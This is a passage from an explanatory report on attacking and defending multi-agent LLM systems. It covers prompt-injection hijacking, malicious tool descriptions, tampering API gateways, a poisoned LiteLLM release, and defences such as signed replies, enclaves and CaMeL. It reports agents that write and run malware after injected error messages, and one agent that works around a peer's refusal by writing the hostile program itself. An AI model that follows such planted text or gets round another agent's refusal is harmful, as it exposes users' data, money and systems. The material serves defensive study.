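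The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5. CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models. For each framework and model, they tried three styles of false error message and two wordings of the user's request, ten times each. They altered the code-running agent so that it recorded a success instead of running the hostile program.

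Triedman and colleagues report that hostile web pages succeeded 45% to 64% of the time, averaged over the models. For AutoGen, the paper's summary appears to swap the averages for web pages and local files. Its rates for individual models average 67% to 77% for web pages and 58% to 64% for local files. The table uses averages calculated from the individual rates.

| System | How it is organised | Web page, average | Web page, highest for one model | Local file, average |
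|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Magentic-One | Central orchestrator with a ledger | 67% | 88% | 58% |
| AutoGen Selector | Central orchestrator | 70% | 98% | 64% |
| AutoGen Round Robin | Fixed order | 77% | 100% | 58% |
| CrewAI | Central orchestrator | 53% | 62% | 58% |
| MetaGPT Data Interpreter | Writes and runs code in a notebook | 49% | 90% | 2% |

These web pages directed the system to a second file. On AutoGen, a page that contained the whole attack succeeded only about 20% of the time, and an image of the attack text succeeded about a third of the time. A filter that checks only text would miss the image.

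The fixed order gave no protection, probably because the code-running agent got a turn in every round whatever the page contained and could see what the reading agent had reported. Fixing the order stops an attacker from adding an agent to the sequence, but it does not limit what an agent does when its turn comes. A fixed order helps only if the designer leaves dangerous agents out of the sequence or controls what they receive.

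### Why careful agents did not make a careful system

GPT-4o never carried out the harmful action when a user asked for it directly, but attacks through hostile web pages succeeded 58% to 90% of the time with the same model, depending on the system. Three older templates for indirect prompt injection almost never worked on the same systems.

The work was divided so that no agent had to take a step that looked harmful. The reading agent only had to report what it found. The orchestrator received a report of a technical fault with a suggested fix, and the code-running agent received an instruction from the orchestrator.

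Warnings also got lost between agents. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but then reported success. The orchestrator, which had received no warning, ordered the coding agent to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write a hostile program. The file-reading agent worked around the refusal by writing one itself and added a comment not to execute it, but another agent executed it.

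Hijacking is less distinct from indirect prompt injection than Triedman and colleagues suggest, since the attacker still plants text in content that a model reads on a user's behalf. Better-written injections might have succeeded more often than the three old templates. But the comparison shows that an owner who tests each agent separately with well-known injections could approve a system that fails as soon as the agents work together.

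Signatures alone would not solve the problem, as with the false reports sent to network controllers. Comparing each report with other evidence is more useful. Ordinary software can check whether a file opened or which status code a web server returned. A hostile server can return a false code, but it cannot fit an instruction to run a program into a three-digit number.

### Do models trust other agents more than people?

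In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Matteo Lupinacci and colleagues tried three ways of getting 18 models to install malware. Seventeen installed it when the user's prompt contained the instructions, and 15 when a document in the agent's knowledge base contained them. All 18 installed it when another agent passed the command on. The researchers conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy.

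The scoring makes each of these totals look worse. A model counted as vulnerable if the attack succeeded at least once in up to 18 attempts. If the chance of success in one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁸

A model that gave in to the attack only 5% of the time would therefore have a 60% chance of failing the test. But this can't fully explain the difference between the three attacks. The most effective prompt worked on every model when it came through another agent, and on 78% of models when it came from a document.

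A more serious problem is that the researchers changed several things at once. In the test with two agents, the second agent's only job was to execute the instructions it received and return the output. It also received a bare command, without the pushy language used in the other tests, and never saw the suspicious document. It might have obeyed because of its job description or the plainer wording, regardless of who sent the command. To isolate the effect of trust between agents, the researchers would have had to give the same agent the same command and change only the stated sender.

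A further test by the same researchers suggests that the tool matters more than the sender. They gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds. All three misused it when the hostile text came from a user or a document, but none did when the request came from another agent, because they used only the computer's address from the message. With a more flexible tool, the attack through another agent worked again on all three. If trust in other agents were the main cause, the attack through another agent should have worked at least as well as the other attacks when the models had the narrow tool.

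The study is therefore good evidence that an agent built to execute whatever it receives will do so, but only weak evidence that models trust agents more than people. The more useful lesson for an owner is to avoid giving any agent such a broad job.

### Newer models and products

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an orchestrator with one agent that searched a staff database and another that sent emails. Only privileged employees could see the private part of the database. The attacker planted text in the public part and waited for a privileged employee to ask a question that retrieved it. The database agent then fetched private records, and its report led the orchestrator to have the email agent send them to the attacker. The access controls worked as designed, but they didn't prevent the leak because the database agent was acting for an employee who was allowed to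 see those records.

GPT-4.1 mini leaked data once in every 4 to 9 queries, depending on the test, and GPT-4.1 once in every 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked data in only one of six set-ups, about once in 500 queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Even at a rate of 1 in 500, an office where 100 employees each make one such query a day has a 63% chance of at least one leak within five days.

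Claude no longer resisted the attack when it had to rely on weaker agents. With Claude as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini running the other agents, the system leaked data once in every 6 to 16 queries. The weaker model had paraphrased the hostile instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the suspicious wording never reached Claude. Naik and colleagues point out that an attacker could get text into such a database by submitting a customer complaint that a business files automatically. The kitchen shop would be vulnerable to this.

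In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) found the same problem in current commercial products. They had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex answer questions from a folder containing one or more forged files. Each forgery was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. The table shows how many of 180 answers were wrong because of a forgery.

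| Product and type of forgery | Strong model reads the files | Cheaper model reads them alone | Strong model delegates to the cheaper one | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several forgeries together | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation itself did little harm, since an equally strong helper caused almost no errors. Most of the errors followed omissions in the cheaper model's reports. When several forgeries were combined, Claude Opus 5 detected the missing reference line every time it read the files itself, but only 96 of 180 reports from the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the problem. Opus gave the wrong answer after 54 of the 84 reports that left it out. It also did so after 21 of the 96 that included it, so part of the failure came from the orchestrator.

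Wang and Mannby made the strong model delegate, and they designed forgeries with flaws that a careful reader could catch. A false correction without those flaws fooled Opus 5 in 175 of 180 cases when the model read the files alone. The only harm in these tests was a wrong answer about a fictional event, which is much less serious than running a hostile program.

Simple remedies reduced errors in a smaller test. Without them, 15 of 40 answers were wrong. Requiring the helper to quote the original record cut this to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable cut it to 1. When the orchestrator read the record itself, no answers were wrong. These samples are too small to rank the remedies.

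### Which agent gets the work

An orchestrator can also choose badly because of how an agent describes itself. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave eight orchestrators, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a choice of four agents, one of which had a dangerous goal. Each agent's label could state its underlying model, how advanced that model was, or whether it came from the same family as the orchestrator, and some labels were false.

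Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the dangerous agent's answer from 26% to 75%. The share in which that answer determined the system's actions rose much less, from 18% to 25%. The models behind the labels also changed in some of the paper's examples, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

Consulting more agents gave only limited protection. When one agent recommended something dangerous and the orchestrator had consulted all four, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. When another agent's evidence contradicted the dangerous advice, the orchestrators still acted on that advice 72% of the time on average. That average covers only the runs in which such a contradiction appeared, so the failure was less common across all runs. The researchers counted 760 runs, out of nearly 28,000,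 in which the dangerous agent kept its authority after a contradiction.

With all four agents consulted, the danger spread in 13% of tasks when a correction came before the first action and in 57% when it came after. Once the system had completed a dangerous action, it undid the harm in only 4% of cases.

Mao and colleagues also tried three defences, all with the MiniMax M3 model. Hiding the labels that name each agent's model improved 20 of 24 measurements, although final harm rose slightly in two of the three programs used to run the agents. Proving that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three programs, because an accurate label does not show that an agent's advice is safe. Requiring a check before action had mixed results and, in one program, raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

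It is hard to say how far hijacking rates have fallen since 2025. The rates Wang and Mannby report are not comparable with those of Triedman and colleagues, because the studies used different attacks and measured different harms. Explicit hostile instructions now seem to work less often, and the 2026 versions of Claude Code and Codex resisted them wherever Wang and Mannby tested this. But a plausible report from a weaker agent can still mislead current orchestrators, and businesses have a strong reason to use weaker agents because they are much cheaper.

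### Tools that put themselves into a task

A hostile tool can enter a task without any hostile web page. An agent chooses among tools by reading a short description of each, which the tool's developer writes. In the notation of Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, a 2026 study, the choice at step i is

Tᵢ = select(Sᵢ, D)

where Sᵢ is the agent's current context and D the set of all the tools' descriptions. Anyone who writes one of those descriptions therefore has some influence over the choice.

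The attacker describes their tool as an aid to a popular tool, for example one that prepares its input or checks its output. The agent then calls the attacker's tool just before or after the popular one. The attacker's tool can alter the information that passes through it, which the researchers call polluting, or request data that other tools have produced, which they call harvesting. In one example, a tool described as a checker for financial data raised every share price in the data by 10%.

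Li and colleagues built software to test 66 real tools from the LangChain and LlamaIndex collections, pairing each with a hostile tool written for it. The agent called the hostile tool alongside 50 of them. The hostile tool could harvest data in 48 cases and pollute it in 45. These counts include any tool for which the attack worked at least once in five rounds, so they indicate how widespread the weakness is but not how reliably an attacker could exploit it. The tests also assume that a developer has already installed the hostile tool. That can happen because developers often import tools in bundles, and some public collections accept submissions without checking them.

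The attack worked more often on more capable models. Agents called the companion tools before their target 75% of the time with GPT-4o, 58% with GPT-OSS-120B and 26% with the smaller Llama 4 Scout, which often failed to recognise that one tool was supposed to depend on another. Four existing defences, tested on ten of the tools, reduced how often agents called the companion by at most 17 percentage points, and sometimes not at all. Most of these defences look for text that seems out of place, but the companion tools' descriptions fit the task.

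Checking a tool's code before installation offers limited protection. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged harmless ones. An agent may also load a tool's description from the developer's server each time it starts, so the description can change after review. Signing the description can reveal such a change, but it does not show that the original was honest.

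Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued 284 attacks on agents and found that the largest class targeted tools and their interfaces. An owner who has studied only hostile web pages has therefore missed part of the problem.

### Decisions for the designer

*SOK*, a taxonomy of attacks on the data and tools that agents use, argues that designers should treat everything in an agent's context as untrusted control flow. In practice, they must decide how much the order of work may change, what agents may report, and which agents may never act after the system has read outside text. These limits should depend on the task, because a system that only looks up delivery dates can safely have much more freedom than one that pays refunds.

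Refunds nearly always follow the same steps, so the kitchen shop can fix those steps in advance. Ordinary software finds the order, checks the purchase date against the policy and calculates the amount, and then a model drafts the reply. No web page or error message can add a step. The shop loses some flexibility with unusual claims, which go to a member of staff.

The orchestrator needs more freedom when troubleshooting, because nobody can predict which manual will solve a problem. It can choose the order, as long as all the agents it can call are read-only. A false error message could then send the web-reading agent to a useless page and waste some money, but it could not start a program or a payment. The shop should also restrict which sites the agent can visit, because the web addresses it requests can carry customer data to an attacker.

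The shop should separate status reports from content. The software that fetches a page can give the orchestrator one of a few fixed results, such as "loaded", "not found" or "timed out". The page's text goes only to the model that writes the answer. This makes the orchestrator somewhat less adaptable, since it can no longer act on a note that a manual has moved. The shop could restore that ability by letting the software follow links within the manufacturer's site.

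Agents should report refusals and warnings with a separate, fixed result that stops the task and alerts a member of staff. Otherwise the orchestrator may look for another agent to do what the first one refused, as happened on AutoGen. When an answer depends on a document, the cheaper reading agent should quote the passage, and the stronger model should receive the original. If that removes most of the saving, the shop may as well have the stronger model read the document.

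The rule about outside text must cover every later step in the task, because hostile text stays in the shared record after the system reads it. But every conversation with the assistant begins with a customer's message, which is itself outside text, so an agent that may never act after outside text cannot take part in any conversation.

For the code-running agent, that is the right answer. In the original design, this agent both calculates refunds and opens the files that customers attach, so the most dangerous component reads some of the least trustworthy material. The shop can replace it with two narrower tools:

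| Component | What it receives | What it may do after outside text enters the task |
|---|---|---|
| Web-reading agent | A question and a list of permitted sites | Read pages, but not log in or submit forms |
| Attachment reader (new) | One file, in an isolated environment with no network access | Extract text and images |
| Refund calculator (new) | An order number, which software checks against the customer's account | Apply a fixed formula |
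| Email tool | A draft reply | Send it to the address on the account and nowhere else |
| Payment tool | An order number and an amount from the calculator | Pay once, to the original payment method, up to a set limit |
| Code-running agent | Requests from staff that involve no outside text | Nothing |

The narrow tools can limit the damage from an attack without recognising it. A hostile message can still get the orchestrator to call the refund calculator, but the calculator accepts only an order number that belongs to the customer. However, two of Lupinacci and colleagues' three attacks still got extra commands through their narrow tool. The software behind each tool must therefore check its input rather than rely on a model to pass on only the safe part.

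The shop should install tools individually and, wherever it can, set their sequence in code. If the courier's tracking tool never needs a helper tool, no description should be able to add one. Software should also fill in each tool's inputs from the order database, so that a tool cannot obtain a customer's address just by requesting it. A tool that runs on the shop's own computers may still be able to read files there, so it must run in isolation.

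Finally, the shop needs records to reconstruct an attack. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the path that content took and the series of decisions that gave each agent permission to act. If the shop records only the path, investigators could see that a sentence from a web page reached the orchestrator, but not why a refund followed. Each call to the payment tool should therefore include the number of the step that requested it and a list of everything the orchestrator had read by then.

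## Checking the gateways that carry the traffic

The narrow tools and fixed steps that protect the kitchen shop rely on the model's instructions arriving unchanged. But all of the shop's model calls pass through a gateway that another company operates. The earlier attacks worked only if a router, a memory system or a model misjudged text that the attacker supplied. An attacker who runs or has taken over the gateway can write the instructions directly.

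### Two encrypted connections with a gap between them

A customer's software connects to the gateway using TLS. The gateway decrypts the request and opens a second TLS connection to the provider, and the reply returns the same way. Even if both connections are secure, the gateway holds the request and the reply in plain text. An eavesdropper elsewhere on the internet would have to break the encryption or obtain a false certificate to read them, but the gateway's operator can read them directly because the customer chose the gateway as the other end of the connection.

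*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) describes two basic attacks that a gateway can carry out. It can alter a tool call, the part of a model's reply that names a tool and its inputs, or it can copy passwords and keys from the traffic. One subtler version of the first attack replaces the name of a software package with that of a malicious one, and another alters calls only under certain conditions. The altered call has the correct format, and the agent has no original to compare it with.

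A customer may also be dealing with more companies than it knows. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) recounts an example from the paper in which a developer buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys it from a wholesaler, who sends the traffic through the gateway company OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. All four companies can read and change everything, but the developer sees only the reseller.

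### What 428 gateways did

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 gateways from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they ran a coding agent through each gateway in an isolated environment, executed every tool call it returned, and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They counted a gateway as malicious only if it had changed a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control.

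One paid gateway and eight free ones did this. Two of the free ones also hid it, one by behaving normally for the first 50 requests and the other by acting only when an agent was working on Rust or Go projects without human approval. A customer who tested either gateway with ten sample requests would have found nothing wrong.

The researchers also planted bait in the traffic. Someone later used the Amazon cloud keys that had passed through 17 of the free gateways, and another free gateway emptied a cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50. These counts are minimums because this method can't detect a gateway that copies a key but never uses it.

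Two further experiments showed how a service that looks honest can end up sending its customers' traffic to strangers. The researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that gateway operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens through it, and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven coding sessions. They also set up badly protected gateways as decoys. Other services sent traffic through the decoys, which handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a hostile operator could have taken control with the simplest of the attacks.

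This sample is weak evidence about established providers. Crosley notes that most of the gateways came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, that most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates, and that the researchers did not test OpenRouter, LiteLLM or services sold to large companies. Even for paid marketplace gateways, one case in 28 gives only a rough estimate of how common tampering is. If the 28 were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 18%. The study does show that people exploit the gateway's position. An established company has the same technical access, and its customers rely on its reputation, contracts and security.

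Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a more conventional part of the market in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They chose 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 to individuals, had English-language sites and took cards or PayPal. They found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 replies to ordinary coding and set-up questions. This is reassuring, but the requests were short and separate, with no real credentials to steal, so the test would have missed a gateway that tampers with replies only in long sessions without human approval.

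The researchers also found that four services returned tool calls when the request had turned tools off, but none did so in a repeat test 11 to 18 days later. For identical requests, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Six services let customers check their account balance, and all six charged exactly the advertised price for the tokens they reported. At one of them, those tokens included the unexplained extra ones, which a customer who checked only the price per token would have missed.

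Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed from the official model's, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. One cheap service answered 70% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 99% for the official service, and did almost as badly in the second round. The cause could be a cheaper model, altered instructions or different settings. The test could also miss partial substitution. In simulations where a quarter of the answers came from the smaller GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT-6 Astra, it detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

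### Whether agents run the altered commands

A changed tool call does harm only if the agent acts on it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, a July 2026 study, tested whether coding agents would do so. The researchers recorded model replies during three real programming tasks, then played them back through their own gateway, inserting one harmful tool call in each run. They wrote 400 such calls, which made 1,200 runs for each set-up. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of them, whether the gateway replaced the whole reply or also rewrote the model's explanation to match the new command.

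Stricter settings did not help. Claude Code's planning mode is meant to be read-only, but only instructions to the model enforce this, so a call that the gateway inserted after the model had answered still ran. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but in these tests the review request went through the same hostile gateway. The researchers did not test the mode in which a person approves each action, so the results do not show whether human approval would help. They also ran each combination of task and harmful call only once per set-up.

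The inserted calls were hard to notice from the finished work. The task completion rate fell by less than one percentage point with two of the models and by about seven points with the other two. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a gateway weaken the security of code that agents wrote. On real bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites, the code failed a hidden security test in 69% of attacked runs, compared with 10.5% of runs without the attack. On programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. Those tests checked whether the code worked, so a developer who saw them pass would have had little reason to look further.

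### Checks on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues tested three checks that customers can install on their own. Crosley reports the results, which all come from artificial examples. The most effective check was an allowlist that blocked commands from downloading from unlisted sites or installing unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 attacks and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the list got past it every time by first placing the harmful program on a permitted site or on the customer's own computer.

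Software that looked for unusual tool calls flagged 89% of the plain attacks and about half of the subtler ones, along with 6.7% of harmless calls. When the researchers allowed only 1% false alarms, it flagged 43.5% of the plain attacks and almost none of the package swaps. The third measure, a permanent log of requests and replies, lets a customer work out afterwards which sessions a bad gateway handled, but it does not stop attacks.

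An allowlist did much worse in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, where it stopped 31% to 44% of harmful calls. This is probably because the attacks in the first study all involved a download or a package, which a list can check, while the later set included harmful changes to files that may mention neither. Of everything the list blocked, 30% to 44% was harmless. A reviewing model that the researchers called directly, rather than through the gateway, stopped 39% to 64% of harmful calls, depending on the model and the style of attack. It never examined edits to existing files, because the agent did not send them for review.

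These results come from coding agents, which can run almost any command. The kitchen shop's narrow tools would limit a hostile gateway much more. The refund calculator would still reject another customer's order number. But the gateway could change a reply's wording, for instance by replacing the shop's telephone number with a fraudster's. The shop can prevent that particular change by having its own software add contact details after the reply arrives.

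### How attackers poisoned LiteLLM

An honest operator can also run a hostile gateway without knowing it. LiteLLM is open-source gateway software that many companies run on their own servers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, where most Python programmers get their packages. The code stole credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It also had access to every request and reply on affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

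Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Help Net Security attributes the incident to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package because its name matches one the company uses internally. Crosley traces it to a PyPI publishing key that the attackers stole through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. If Crosley is right, the malicious versions came from the project's genuine PyPI page, and checking the package's name would not have exposed them. In either case, a company that had fixed its installation to an earlier version and checked the file's fingerprint would not have installed the malicious versions automatically.

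Attackers could exploit later flaws without a poisoned package. On 1 October 2026 the advisory database for Python packages added eleven entries for LiteLLM, most of which had been public elsewhere since June. The most serious for a gateway, CVE-2026-84377, let any user with a valid login make the software send the gateway's provider keys to a server the user chose. This is a confused deputy problem, because the gateway was entitled to use the keys and the user was not. The software checked requests against an incomplete list of forbidden settings. LiteLLM had already fixed a similar gap in April.

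Fixes for CVE-2026-84377 appeared from 9 August, and Crosley found that none of the eleven entries lists versions from 1.97.0 onwards as affected. Updating does not recover a stolen key, so companies that gave logins to people they did not fully trust while running an affected version should also replace their provider keys.

### Signed replies from the provider

The customer's checks all depend on judging whether a command looks harmful. If the provider signed its replies, the customer's software could instead check whether the command came from the provider. Only the provider and the customer would have to take part, whereas BGPsec needs the cooperation of everyone along the path.

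The signature has to survive ordinary handling. Honest gateways often reorder the fields in a reply or change its spacing, and either change would break a signature on the exact bytes. Luo and colleagues designed a system called sign-c that signs only what determines the agent's next action. For each reply, it signs the values

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here s identifies the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request, and c is the tool calls in the reply together with the reason the model stopped. κ puts the contents into a standard form, and H turns the result into a short fingerprint. The customer's software calculates the same values from the request it sent and the reply it received, and lets the agent act only if they match the signature. Including the session and turn prevents a gateway from reusing an old reply, and including the request prevents it from asking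 the model a different question and passing on the signed answer.

A gateway could also remove the signature and make it look as if the provider doesn't sign its replies. The customer's software must therefore know beforehand that the provider signs them, and reject any that are unsigned. It must also get the provider's public key by a route the gateway does not control, such as the original installation or a direct connection to the provider.

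In tests on new-api, a widely used open-source gateway, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. The researchers ran the signing component themselves in front of the models, but in ordinary use the provider would have to run it. No large provider appears to offer this. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, Luo and colleagues reported the same in May, and in October Crosley was still waiting for providers to introduce it.

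*The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a common format in which providers sign each reply along with the model's name and the time. Providers would also publish a DNS record stating whether they sign every reply. The proposal is one person's draft, of the kind anyone may submit to the internet's standards body, and it expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

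The two designs also protect different parts of a reply, and the shop would need both parts signed. Flores's design signs the assistant's text but not the data structure around it, which usually carries tool calls, so a gateway could apparently still change a command. Luo and colleagues' sign-c protects the command but leaves the text unsigned, so a gateway could still change what the assistant tells the shop's customers.

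When a reply arrives in pieces, an agent may act on an early piece before the signature arrives at the end. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed statements for replies that pass through several intermediaries, meant to detect inserted, removed or reordered pieces. The agent would still have to wait for the relevant check before acting.

A signature does not keep a request secret, so a gateway could still copy any password in it. As with signed agent reports, the signature also does not show that the content is safe, so the provider would sign a tool call prompted by a hostile web page. A provider can also sign a false model name, although the customer would then have lasting evidence of the lie.

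### A relay its operator cannot read

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a system that needs nothing new from the provider. It runs part of the gateway in an enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the people who run the machine. The hardware can produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program is running there. The rest stays on the operator's ordinary computer, which the design treats as hostile.

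Before the customer sends anything, the operator publishes the source code of the relay, the small program that will run in the enclave. The customer, or the customer's coding agent, reviews the code and builds the program from it. The customer's software checks that the operator has entered the same release in a public log, then saves the program's fingerprint. The operator therefore cannot secretly give one customer a different version.

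At the start of a session, the customer's software sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns an attestation containing the program's fingerprint, the random number and a fingerprint of the current connection's certificate. These show that the reviewed program is running, that the attestation is new, and that the connection ends inside the enclave. If any of them is wrong, the software does not send the request. Some attested gateways let customers check only after the gateway has received the request, which is too late to keep it secret.

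The relay then forwards the request to the provider and returns the reply, without changing either. The operator's computer chooses the provider and account by name, and the relay looks up the address in a fixed list in the reviewed program. This design is safer than LiteLLM's list of forbidden settings because the operator cannot supply an address. In tests, all four attacks that Liu and colleagues describe worked on an ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS.

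The relay contains 851 lines of code, few enough for one person to read. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. The researchers planted ten faults in it to test whether coding agents could help review it. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. One of the faults Codex missed affected where requests were sent, so a customer should not rely on a single automated review.

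AEGIS adds about six milliseconds to a small request, two from the enclave and the rest from the relay itself. The delay rises to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for four megabytes. This is still short compared with the second or so a model usually takes to answer.

The protection depends on the hardware working as its maker promises, the provider being honest, and the code review catching any fault that matters. Researchers have broken other enclaves. The relay also accepts any certificate for the provider's name that a public authority has issued. The Softaculous hijackers obtained a genuine certificate for a site they did not own, and someone who did the same to a model provider could impersonate it to the relay. The relay's designers considered accepting only the provider's current key, but then each time the provider changed its key, requests would fail until the operator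 released a new version of the relay.

AEGIS protects the bytes the gateway carries but lets the untrusted operator choose the upstream account. In networking terms, it secures the data plane and leaves much of the control plane exposed. The operator can refuse requests, delay them or choose any permitted provider. A permitted destination may itself be a gateway, such as OpenRouter, which was included in the tests and receives requests in plain text like any other gateway. Customers should therefore read the list of destinations as carefully as the code.

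The choice of account could also undo some of the secrecy. In the leaked-key experiment, the researchers could see other people's sessions because they held the account behind the key. If a provider lets account holders read stored requests, a gateway operator who holds the account could read what the enclave had hidden. The tests of AEGIS did not cover this. A customer could ask for an account with such storage turned off, but AEGIS does not prove that the operator has used it.

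The operator can also see the size and timing of each piece of a reply, and other researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns. The provider keys remain on the operator's computer, so an attack like the one on LiteLLM could still steal them. Because the relay changes nothing, it cannot translate between providers' formats, which is one reason companies buy gateways.

### Choosing a gateway

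People need a reason to adopt each of these protections. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* proposes introducing cryptographic protections in stages, each with an immediate benefit for those who adopt it, and demonstrates a version that works with LiteLLM. Until such products are common, a buyer has four main options.

| Option | Who can read or change the traffic | What the buyer must still manage |
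|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to each provider | The provider | Separate keys and bills, and switching when one provider fails |
| Run a gateway on its own servers | The provider, and anyone who compromises the gateway | Updates, logins and a store of valuable provider keys |
| Buy an ordinary gateway service | The provider, the gateway company and any companies behind it | Contracts, billing checks and limits on what agents can do |
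| Buy an attested gateway service | The provider and any gateway among the permitted destinations, if the assumptions hold | Code review, and the operator's choice of account |

A small business that uses one or two providers should usually connect to them directly. It loses the single bill and automatic switching that a gateway offers, but a programmer can easily write code to switch between two providers. Companies with many teams and models gain more from a gateway, and running their own avoids giving an outside company access to the traffic.

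A reasonable policy for a company that runs its own gateway is to wait several days before installing ordinary releases, but to install security fixes as soon as someone has checked the official notice. Installing every new version immediately would have exposed the company to the malicious LiteLLM releases in March, while waiting for months would have left it open to the key-stealing flaw that the August versions fixed. The company should also give each provider key a spending limit and replace the keys regularly.

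A buyer of a commercial service should ask which companies handle the traffic after the gateway, whose provider accounts the gateway uses, what each company stores, and how soon each must report a break-in, and should get the answers written into the contract. The buyer can also send some of the same requests directly to the provider each month and compare the responses and token counts. Wu and colleagues' results show that these comparisons can expose an inflated bill or a much weaker model but can miss a model that is swapped only occasionally.

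If a vendor offers attestation, the buyer should find out which program it covers and whether the buyer's software checks the attestation before sending a request. An attestation for a large program that nobody outside the vendor has read gives little assurance.

The kitchen shop could divide its traffic by risk. It would send requests from the orchestrator and the code-running agent, along with those for refund replies, directly to the provider, because a changed reply could cost money or expose customers' files. The gateway could still handle drafts of product descriptions, which contain no private data and which staff read before publishing.

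## Keeping outside text away from control decisions

A provider's signature on a tool call doesn't show whether a hostile web page prompted it. Unlike modern telephone networks, language models have no separate channel for commands, but a designer can decide which model reads outside text and what that model can do. Several research systems work this way. In benchmark tests, the strictest ones stopped every attempt to make them take an action their owners had not allowed, but completed fewer of their users' tasks.

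### Planning before reading

In the simplest design, the agent chooses all its actions before it reads anything from outside. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this plan-then-execute. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The model plans to read the calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. Software runs these two steps in order. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third step or change the address, because the model chose the steps and the address before the software read the calendar.

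The entry can still change the content of the email to the boss. The plan also does not protect against hostile text in the user's own request, since the model reads the request to make the plan.

A stricter version, the action selector, never shows the model the results of its actions, so text in those results can't influence it. The model can do little more than choose from a list of actions. A support chatbot of this kind might only be able to send a customer a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password.

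### The dual-model pattern

Many tasks require a model to read outside text, for example to summarise an email. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, sits between them.

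When the user requests a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the resulting summary as VAR2, and displays it when the privileged model instructs it to. The privileged model directs these steps without reading the email.

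Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and because a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to extract the address. A hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The system then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

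### A support request in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values depend on which others. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value's labels record its sources and who may read it. Before a tool runs, a policy receives the tool's name, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

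CaMeL trusts its user, so the kitchen shop can't safely let customers type requests to the privileged model. Suppose instead that a member of staff asks the system to answer the question in case 5127 from the manufacturer's warranty page and email the customer. The customer had asked whether the warranty covers a split seal. The program might run like this:

| Step | Labels on the result | Check before the tool runs |
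|---|---|---|
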